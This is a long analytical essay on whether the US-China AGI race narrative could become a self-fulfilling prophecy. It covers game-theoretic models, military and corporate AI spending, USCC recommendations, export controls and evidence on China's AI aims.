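# Is the US-China AGI race narrative a self-fulfilling prophecy? The national-security debate

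## What counts as an arms race, and when belief in one can create it

The US-China AGI race narrative is the claim that the United States and China are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that whichever builds it first will gain a lasting advantage. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. Many American officials and technology executives accept some version of this claim, and in November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, recommended a state-led programme to reach AGI first.

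The narrative combines two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that China is trying to beat the United States to AGI. The second is about what the winner would gain, which believers often describe as a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals. China could be racing to build AGI even if AGI would give the winner no such advantage, or the advantage could be real while only one country is pursuing it.

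An early warning about this kind of talk came from Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They treated the rhetoric of a race and an actual race as separate dangers, and saw in both a temptation to cut corners on safety and a higher risk of conflict. They also granted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, among them China's announcement that it aimed to lead the world in AI. (Ó hÉigeartaigh's later essay "The Most Dangerous Fiction", from 2025, disputes that China is racing to AGI.)

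Harding, Turobov and colleagues (2026), in the Cambridge University essay collection *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, make the stronger claim that the arms-race framing can make itself true. Verity Harding, DeepMind's first global head of policy, calls it "a self-fulfilling prophecy that fosters nationalism", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. She adds that no country can ever have won because AI has no finish line. Yet she also thinks competition between nations over AI is inevitable, according to the publisher's summary, the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026). On this view, the framing turns a rivalry that would exist anyway into a zero-sum race, which is a much narrower claim than saying it creates the rivalry.

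### What a prophecy must do to fulfil itself

The phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, who defined it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) as "a false definition of the situation" that prompts new behaviour, which then makes the false idea come true. In Merton's parable, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and within two days the bank is insolvent. Merton also described a case much closer to the US-China one, in which two nations become convinced that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps bring war about. Those who predicted it then cite events as proof that they were right all along.

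Applied to AGI, the definition sets three conditions: belief in the race must change what the United States does, that American conduct must change what China does, and the race must not have been going to happen otherwise.

Merton required the belief to be false at the start, which is hard to establish when the belief concerns the intentions of a secretive government. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) allows the belief to be merely arbitrary, meaning that a different belief would have produced a different reality. In Biggs's example, police attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. There may be no clear answer to whether the crowd was peaceable beforehand, so it is better to ask whether it would have dispersed if the police had held off, which is the same question as the third condition.

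Biggs adds that at least some of the people involved must misread the order of cause and effect. This would happen if China began a crash programme in response to an American one, and American officials concluded that China had planned it all along.

China also does not need to believe the race narrative to fulfil it. In the crowd example, people fight back when police attack them because the attack has changed their options, even if they don't accept the police's opinion of them. US export controls, which limit China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, could affect China in the same way, whatever its leaders think of AGI.

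The charge that a prophecy fulfilled itself is easier to make than to prove, even in the case of Merton's bank. Biggs reviews statistical studies of American bank failures, including those in the Chicago panic of 1932, where Merton's parable is set. Runs did force sound banks to suspend withdrawals. But the banks that failed permanently already differed financially from the survivors, and there is little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. Critics of the race narrative face the same problem, because a rival that Washington provoked into racing looks much like one that would have raced anyway.

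### When talk of a race can start one

Whether belief can start a race between two states depends on what each would gain by racing alone. Suppose each state either holds back or races, with the payoffs below. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

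Let *p* be the probability that the United States assigns to China racing. Holding back is then worth 4(1 − *p*) + 0*p*, or 4 − 4*p*, and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 1*p*, or 3 − 2*p*. Racing is the better choice only when *p* is above one half.

In this game, both states do best if both hold back, and each would do so if it trusted the other. But if a speech or a commission's report raises *p*, the US estimate of the chance that China will race, from 40 to 60 percent, racing becomes the sensible choice for the United States. China reasons in the same way, so signs of an American race lead China to race too, and a belief that was false at the start can create the race.

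If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5(1 − *p*) + 1*p*, or 5 − 4*p*, which is one point more than holding back whatever the value of *p*. Both states race and get 1 each, when they could have had 4 each. Talk about the rival's intentions doesn't change this. A state would race even if it were certain that the other would hold back, so a prophecy of a race would come true in this game without being self-fulfilling.

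Game theorists call the version with a payoff of 3 a Stag Hunt and the version with a payoff of 5 a Prisoner's Dilemma. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used the pair to study how states that would all prefer peace can still end up arming. A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to be safer make another less safe. In the Stag Hunt, the hunters will catch a stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts, and a hunter leaves to chase a rabbit only for fear that someone else is about to. Jervis observed that a hunter who merely voices this suspicion leads the others to expect the speaker to leave. They then become more likely to leave themselves, which makes leaving more rational for the speaker too.

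Much of the dispute about the AGI race is over which of these games the two states are in. *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* (Capri, 2026) describes their position in military AI as a prisoner's dilemma. If the same were true of AGI, the charge that the race narrative is self-fulfilling would mostly fail, because each state would have reason to race whatever it expected the other to do.

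People can also misjudge the game by overlooking one of its possible outcomes. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. Its writer favoured the railway after considering Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, but he never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

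The race narrative affects the payoffs as well as *p*, because it makes a claim about the prize. Jervis thought that the strongest driver of the security dilemma is the fear of being exploited, of holding back while the other side does not. The Stag Hunt example supports this. If the state left behind loses its independence, so that its payoff is −8 instead of 0, racing has the higher expected payoff as soon as *p* passes 10 percent. Someone who believes in a decisive strategic advantage therefore needs very little evidence about China to favour racing.

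The American debate over the hydrogen bomb, another of Jervis's cases, involved the same disagreement. Opponents of a crash programme thought the US had a wide enough margin of safety to withstand a Soviet lead. Advocates held that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

Repetition can sustain cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Jervis notes that when the players expect to meet indefinitely, the game behaves much like a Stag Hunt. Repetition would not help if the winner gained a decisive strategic advantage, because the winner would face no next round. "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on the threat of sabotage, which would have to reduce what a side gains by racing while the other holds back.

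The Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma are heavy simplifications. Real governments watch each other and adjust, they can race to varying degrees, and companies do most of the building in AI. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article in the *American Political Science Review*, argues that the two games are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. The games still show that belief can cause a race under some payoffs and not under others, so any argument for or against the claim that the race narrative is self-fulfilling needs to address the payoffs.

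### Scharre's case against the term "arms race"

The race narrative can be a self-fulfilling prophecy only if an AI arms race is not already under way. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that there was no such race. His premise is that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than a weapon like a missile or a tank, and that the countries that adopt it early will gain mostly through higher productivity.

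Industrialisation is a precedent for technology shifting the balance of military power. In 1790 Europe produced about a quarter of the world's manufactures and China about a third. By 1900 Europe's share was 62 percent and China's was six percent, and European military dominance rested on that industrial wealth. Scharre therefore accepts that nations may well be in a technology race, but objects to calling it an arms race.

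Scharre takes his definition of an arms race from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. It requires abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more nations at the same time, caused by their military rivalry rather than by domestic factors. The rivals must also have roughly comparable strength and closely interdependent foreign and defence policies. Military spending normally grows by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race the rate exceeds 10 percent and may reach 20 to 25 percent.

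The United States and China arguably meet the requirements of comparable strength and interdependence, but the case for calling their rivalry an arms race fails on spending. Bloomberg Government found about $5 billion of AI research and development in the US defence budget for fiscal 2020, or about 0.7 percent of the total. That figure doesn't directly test Wallace's threshold, which is a growth rate, and even a tiny share of the budget can grow very fast. Still, it is hard to see how spending on that scale could have been exhausting any country's treasury.

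Scharre prefers to call the competition a security dilemma, but still expects it to cause harm, partly by speeding up warfare. If one military lets machines make more of its decisions in order to react faster, its rivals may feel obliged to follow, until fighting moves too fast for people to control escalation or end a war. Stock exchanges have had a similar problem with "flash crashes", when automated trading makes prices fall suddenly. Regulators can respond by halting trading, but nobody has the equivalent power to halt a war.

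Scharre also fears that militaries will skip tests to field AI before their competitors do. His example is the V-22 Osprey, a tilting-rotor aircraft that had a series of fatal crashes while the Pentagon was developing it. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard called "vortex ring state". In April 2000 that hazard caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, and no foreign competitor was involved, so the case shows that haste led to less testing but not how much haste a rival would add. He acknowledges, though, that militaries have strong reasons of their own to want weapons that work.

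Scharre therefore advises states to avoid messages that might encourage others to take shortcuts, such as the claim of an "AI arms race". *Killer Apps*, Scharre's earlier essay in *Foreign Affairs* (2019), argued more starkly that the real danger to each country is less that it will fall behind than that the perception of a race will lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems. On this argument, belief in a race is self-fulfilling only in a limited sense, because it produces the rush to deploy but need not produce the spending or a programme to build AGI.

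### Wallace's test in 2026

The American numbers have since changed. The Pentagon's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) seeks an increase of about 42 percent, with $53.6 billion for "drone dominance" and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. Most of this money would go to one office for autonomous warfare, whose budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in one year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

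For AI specifically, *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reports a request of $29.5 billion, or 2 percent of the total. An unofficial tally, *PB27 · Department of War · Inside Analysis*, gives $58.5 billion for AI of all kinds, or 4 percent. Even the smaller figure is six times Bloomberg Government's estimate for 2020, although that estimate covered research and the newer figure covers infrastructure.

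Growth of 42 percent would be several times Wallace's threshold, but Congress looks unlikely to approve it. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) puts the full request at $1.45 trillion. Of that, $350 billion, including $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", depends on a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that can pass the Senate by a simple majority. Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) quotes Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, as saying in November that a $350 billion package is "not going to happen". Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reports that the start-up money for a new autonomous warfare command depends on the same bill.

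Without the $350 billion, the percentage increase depends on the baseline. The Pentagon's 42 percent figure implies a current budget of about $1.02 trillion, so the Senate's $1.1 trillion would be roughly an 8 percent increase before inflation, not far above Wallace's normal range. The unofficial tally compares only the regular, discretionary part of each year's budget, which gives a 28 percent increase.

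A high figure would not settle the matter either. Wallace's definition requires China's military spending to surge at the same time, and the rivalry to be the cause. But the American request also pays for shipyards, pay rises and new barracks, and Rogers said Venezuela and Iran had created a shortfall in the defence budget.

The clearly abnormal growth is in private spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026...*). The plans for 2026 that Fortune listed in October 2026, in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*, add up to about $740 billion: about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. That is around 80 percent more than in 2025,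 and half the size of the Pentagon's total request.

Wallace's definition excludes all of this spending because it is not military. Scharre argued in 2021 that private investment makes the totals bigger but the word "arms" less apt, because little of it goes into weapons. The four companies are also competing with one another. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. If Ferguson is right, most of the measurable spending could belong to the race among companies. Commercial rivalry would explain much of it even if China had no AI industry, so the boom is weak evidence that belief in a race with China has changed American conduct.

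### From military AI to AGI

Scharre's paper concerns military AI and does not consider a race to AGI. This limit matters more than any of these figures, because such a race could take place entirely in company data centres and never appear in a defence budget.

In October 2025 Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the military contest between the United States and China is "clearly not an arms race" in the academic sense, with AI at about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget. He called it an "adoption competition". Even if American labs are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, he reasoned, a lead of one year "means nothing" because the US military is at least five years, and perhaps ten, behind the frontier in putting AI to use. The contest depends on which military learns to use the technology well. By the same reasoning, diffusion, the spread of AI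 through an economy, matters more than being first to build the most capable model.

This reasoning suits a technology that both sides obtain at about the same time and then have to learn to use. Believers in the race narrative think AGI would be different. A system that could do the work of AI researchers might turn a lead of months into one that no rival could close, and its owner might not have to wait for a slow bureaucracy to adopt it. If they are right, the gain from racing while the other side holds back is large enough to make the contest a Prisoner's Dilemma, and reassurance about China's intentions would not stop it. If Scharre's picture holds for AGI too, arriving first is worth little more than arriving second, and the two states would be in something like a Stag Hunt, where careless talk of a race can help start one.

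## How the race claim entered US policy

The top recommendation in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. The commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch money and authority for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give AI-related items a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest procurement priority, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first.

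The recommendation set no budget, did not say who would run the programme and included no safety measures. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios in February 2025 that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, but that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". When the interviewer asked about losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks and said he would rather the US government had the technology than the Chinese government.

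Even the goal was unclear. The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, then added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equalled people would not meet this second standard, which comes close to describing superintelligence.

Kuiken's main argument, made at a hearing on the report, was that the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China reached AGI first (The Washington Times, 2024). Jacob Helberg, another commissioner and then an adviser to the chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir, made a similar argument from history. He told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power, according to a post titled *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes*. Helberg also told Reuters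 that "China is racing towards AGI", but this claim about China's actions in 2024 needs separate evidence.

### The evidence for a Chinese AGI programme

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, objected on the day of publication that the report contained no such evidence. Lovely found only a few mentions of AGI in its almost 800 pages, all in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it.

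The recommendation's wording fits this criticism, since it defines AGI and lists American measures without mentioning any Chinese effort to build AGI. The report's introduction does describe a Chinese drive for global dominance in AI, but it lists AI alongside semiconductors, aviation, batteries and robotics, and a government can want to lead an industry without trying to build AGI.

Lovely also found basic errors, including references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and a description of the company OpenAI as "a closed model". These errors are reasons to doubt how carefully the commission had studied AI, but they don't show that it was wrong about China. Lovely compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defence officials warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. New intelligence later showed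 that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles while the Americans had dozens, but by then the warnings had helped justify a large build-up.

Lovely did not claim to know that China wasn't racing. The commissioners also received classified briefings and put some of what they learned in a classified annex, so they may have had evidence they could not publish. But Kuiken's account suggests that the proposal did not depend on such evidence. He said he had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them that China was further ahead than they had thought.

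That is a precautionary argument. As in the Stag Hunt where falling behind is ruinous, it requires very little evidence about China. Lovely's objection leaves Helberg's claim about China unsupported, but it doesn't refute Kuiken's argument, which depends on how much the winner would gain. The recommendation included no evidence about that gain either.

### Who promoted the race, and for what

The commission was repeating a claim that had circulated in Washington since 2017, when China's State Council announced its aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. "When the Chips are Down" (2026), a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, traces the narrative from 2017 to 2025. Much of its argument appears in a companion article in Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article follows the claim through advertisements, congressional testimony, industry papers and lobbying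 documents, and describes what each speaker wanted from the government. It then compares the claim with Chinese policy documents and the views of China specialists.

Some of the people who made the race claim wanted public money. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI sought billions of dollars from the government in 2017, telling intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official came to see this as a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI and later co-wrote "Superintelligence Strategy", told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more on AI than the United States. Scale AI received a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022.

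Others cited competition with China to argue for less regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting areas such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, on the ground that it would "let China take the lead on AI". In its submission to the government's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and gave competition with China as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data.

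A third use of the claim was to argue for export controls. The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called in 2021 for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and the Biden administration introduced sweeping controls in October 2022. Both Transformer and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attribute the 2022 controls partly to fear that China would reach AGI first. The timing leaves some doubt about how much that fear contributed. ChatGPT came out a month after the controls, and according to Transformer, key members of the administration became increasingly concerned about AGI only then.

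Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" (2024) called for a trillion-dollar American build-out of chips and electricity to beat China to AGI. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected AGI within a few years and considered it a decisive strategic technology. If both are true, whoever has the most chips and electricity in those years has the best chance of winning. The essay also warned that the Chinese Communist Party would start taking AGI seriously, which implies that it had not yet done so in 2024. An American build-out on that scale would probably make it do so. Shortly after publishing the essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

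None of this shows that the claim is false, since people often profit from saying things that are true. The companion article acknowledges that some advocates have sincere and legitimate concerns. A financial interest is a reason to check a claim independently, and that applies to the article too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation the article lists among the groups that appear to have shaped Biden's AI policy. The foundation also funds the centre where the article's author is a resident journalist, and Hashim, who co-wrote the paper, edits Transformer.

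The historical method can establish that lobbyists invoked China and that policies they liked followed, but it also has trouble showing that the argument changed officials' decisions. An official who already wanted light regulation may have welcomed the argument without needing it. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that attaching the word China to anything in Washington will "get it done". If so, people use the race claim partly to get approval for policies they want for other reasons.

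### What became of the Manhattan Project

There is no public evidence that Congress or the administration funded the USCC's programme. When Kuiken spoke to Axios in February 2025, the commissioners were still promoting the report to lawmakers and officials, and Congress was busy with its budget bill.

The Trump administration kept the idea of an AI race with China but defined winning mainly as the spread of American technology, rather than the development of AGI. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. According to Transformer, the plan pursues this mainly by getting as much of the world as possible to use American technology. It also calls for fewer regulations, faster approval of data centres and more government purchases of AI, especially by the Pentagon. Several senior officials believed in a race with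 China but did not believe that AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said that winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack".

The USCC also turned to other technologies in 2025. Its most prominent technology proposal was a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030, which Breaking Defense covered under the headline *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) also includes proposals on biotechnology and on renting advanced chips to Chinese users through the cloud instead of selling them. One recommendation on advanced technology competition is classified and may cover AGI.

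The reasoning behind the quantum goal closely resembles Kuiken's case for AGI. The commission warned that being first could have irreversible consequences, and wrote that it "presumes" China is racing to build a quantum computer able to break codes and is probably hiding its most advanced work. China may well be doing so, and secrecy would be unsurprising in codebreaking, but a lack of evidence will never change the minds of officials who presume a race and expect the rival to hide it.

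*Two Loops*, a March 2026 working paper by the USCC's own researchers, distinguishes American from Chinese aims in AI. It separates AGI from what it calls China's "General AI", which is directed at goals such as manufacturing productivity. In a later press release, the USCC described the two countries as pursuing "fundamentally different theories of how AI leadership is won". This distinction is hard to reconcile with Helberg's 2024 statement, although it does not rule out a Chinese interest in AGI.

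By August 2026 Kuiken, now the commission's vice-chair, was promoting a national data strategy. In an interview about a new USCC report on Chinese data policy, he called the strategy the commission's most important recommendation, according to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网 relaying Reuters.

The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has one chapter on data and another on China's bid to control the "AI stack", from chips to models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarises its proposals on AI. The commission wants independent security assessments of Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, before they are used for sensitive purposes in the United States. It would also require exporters of advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales do not use up manufacturing capacity America needs.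 The summary mentions no AGI programme, so AGI no longer appears to be the commission's public priority, although competition with China over AI still is.

### The same race, opposite chip policies

Belief in a race has not produced a consistent policy even on chips. Anthropic and many China hawks want tighter export controls to preserve the American lead. *US House committee urges stricter controls to win AI chip race* (Whitford, 2026) describes an April 2026 committee report that made a similar case. Jensen Huang, who ran the chipmaker Nvidia until November 2026, argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world, and that tighter controls would push China to make its own chips. David Sacks has likewise said it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips.

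In December 2026 Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* traced this split to a disagreement about what happens once AI models can build their successors without human help. The hawks think the leader may then gain a decisive advantage, so even a short delay in tightening controls could be damaging. Huang's side expects this capability to be another step in the ordinary development of AI, in which case keeping China dependent on American hardware looks more valuable than keeping it behind.

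The administration has acted on both views. It has licensed exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and in November 2026 it closed a loophole that let Chinese developers rent American computing power in overseas data centres. In Rhodium's scenarios for 2030, the United States has between three and 17 times as much computing power as Chinese companies, depending on American policy and on how many chips China can make itself.

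Officials can infer very little about what to do from the claim that the US is in a race with China. Policy depends much more on the belief that the winner gains a decisive advantage, and that belief favours the controls that China is most likely to see as hostile.

### Oversight at home

President Trump postponed an executive order on AI oversight on 21 May 2026, hours before the signing ceremony, and gave competition with China as the reason. The order would have created a voluntary framework for companies to share new models with the government before release, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026). Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

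The signing may also have been postponed for a more mundane reason. Some of the people who spoke to Nextgov for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several technology chief executives could not attend. The delay was short, and by 2 June Trump had issued an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Participation remained voluntary. The race claim may have weakened the order's wording, but it did not stop Trump from issuing it.

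The government was also willing to hold back a leading American company that month. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that the government banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It used export control law because no AI safety law was available.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down together and on democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with China. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call. Trump refused, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and that he wanted to keep America ahead of China. Altman and Amodei had warned about China for years, and Trump was now using the same argument against them. Sacks accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hinder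 newer competitors. Critics had also accused the race's promoters of self-interest.

Trump's refusal of a slowdown is the clearest case of the race claim being used to reject restraint, though it is hard to know whether the claim determined his decision. He also dismissed the companies' fears as "a hoax" and suggested that strong regulation would bankrupt them, so he might have refused even if China had no AI industry.

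### Whether company rivalry would have been enough

Amodei's appeal also suggests that competition among American companies could drive the race, whatever they believe about China. He said that voluntary action by a single company would not be enough. A company that paused alone would risk losing customers and researchers to its American competitors. Sacks replied that companies worried by their own unreleased models should slow down and stop pretending that they needed "anyone else's permission". They may not legally need permission, but the first company to slow down would still face that commercial risk.

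Company rivalry could therefore explain most of the private spending on data centres, but it cannot explain why the government declined to coordinate a slowdown when the heads of the leading laboratories supported one. On this account, belief in a race with China discouraged the government from restraining American companies more than it made those companies hurry.

Export controls are harder to explain without China, because they cost American chipmakers sales and competition among American laboratories would give Washington little reason to impose them. They are the strongest evidence that beliefs about China have changed US policy, even if fear of China's military would have led to some of them without any belief in AGI.

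## Whether China is racing to AGI, or reacting to the United States

The race narrative is self-fulfilling only if American policy changed what China does and China was not heading for a race anyway. Both conditions depend on what China was originally trying to do. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's "The Most Dangerous Fiction", first published in 2025 and now a chapter in Rangeley and Fairfax's collection *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, argues that China was not trying to reach AGI first.

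### What Ó hÉigeartaigh calls a fiction

Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that the United States and China compete over AI, but calls it a fiction that China is racing the United States to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance. The chapter describes this story as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Another passage making this case, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), holds that the narrative "began as" a fiction and in significant respects remains one. That wording allows that the story may have become partly true since.

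*China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, an essay by Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke for The Wire China, sets out the evidence about China. The steps below come from the essay.

1. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent. They see current AI methods as a promising step towards it, but probably not enough.
2. China's top leaders have not made AGI a national priority, and it is unclear whether they want it. They want AI to help move the economy away from low-cost exports, which requires ordinary companies to adopt it.
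3. In 2024 the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek released models that, in the essay's view, matched the Western frontier. The government responded by promoting adoption through its AI+ Initiative, and there was no sign of a Manhattan Project for AGI.
4. A race to AGI does exist, but American companies are running it against each other and using the prospect of Chinese AGI as a justification.

The third step matters most, because a government that wanted AGI would have had good reason to fund a push for it just when its companies seemed to be catching up.

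Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks that the fiction of a race could bring about a real one, according to Transformer. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. If that happens, it will probably be because of how Chinese officials interpret American conduct. Leaders who do not expect AGI soon might still decide that they cannot let a hostile power pursue it alone.

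There are some early signs of this. The Wire China essay points out that the international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and that Washington put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens with a line about a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. One remark at a conference is thin evidence, but it is relevant because it concerns how American words affect a Chinese debate.

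### China's plans and spending

China's published plans support Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer considers the country's most comprehensive AI blueprint, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, China says only that it will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which is less dramatic than the English term. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, much as Scharre does. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that achieving AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal.

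Public plans are weak evidence of what a secretive government wants, though a promise to explore paths to AGI is slight evidence of interest. Spending is harder to disguise. According to Transformer, the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state-led attempt to reach AGI through ever larger models would require. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. This comparison exaggerates the gap between the two countries, because Zhipu is far smaller than Alibaba or ByteDance. But Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, also puts China's spending on AI infrastructure at a fraction of America's.

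China might be spending less because it cannot buy enough chips, rather than because it lacks interest in AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' choices to both constraints on the industry and Beijing's policies. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for labs with fewer advanced chips and less capital. If chips are the main constraint, American export controls are part of the reason China is not racing, and its restraint is weak evidence of what it would do with more chips.

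Beijing's handling of Nvidia's H200 chips helps distinguish the two explanations. When Washington allowed their sale to China, the Chinese government made companies get its approval before buying them. Graylin, who has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, wrote in 2026 that apparently none had been sold, citing remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. A government racing to AGI would want those chips immediately. Beijing seems to have cared more about building its own chip industry. That priority is hard to reconcile with a belief that the next few years will decide who dominates the world, but it is compatible with a slower plan to reach AGI on Chinese hardware.

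### The evidence on the other side

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. Their companies also face competition at home that *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) calls "brutal". This rivalry could push Chinese companies towards AGI without any decision by Beijing, just as rivalry pushes American companies towards it. Graylin writes that before January 2025, neither government knew much about what DeepSeek had achieved. If Beijing could overlook a breakthrough by a Chinese company, the fact that its plans don't include AGI is a poor guide to how close Chinese companies are to building it.

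Chinese models are not far behind American ones. Graylin estimates that the gap between the two countries' best models has shrunk to two or three months, from 12 to 14. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese.

According to a joint report published on 20 November 2026 by the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on China, leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses. The state keeps them going through investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. In September an American AI company reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees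 conclude that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity.

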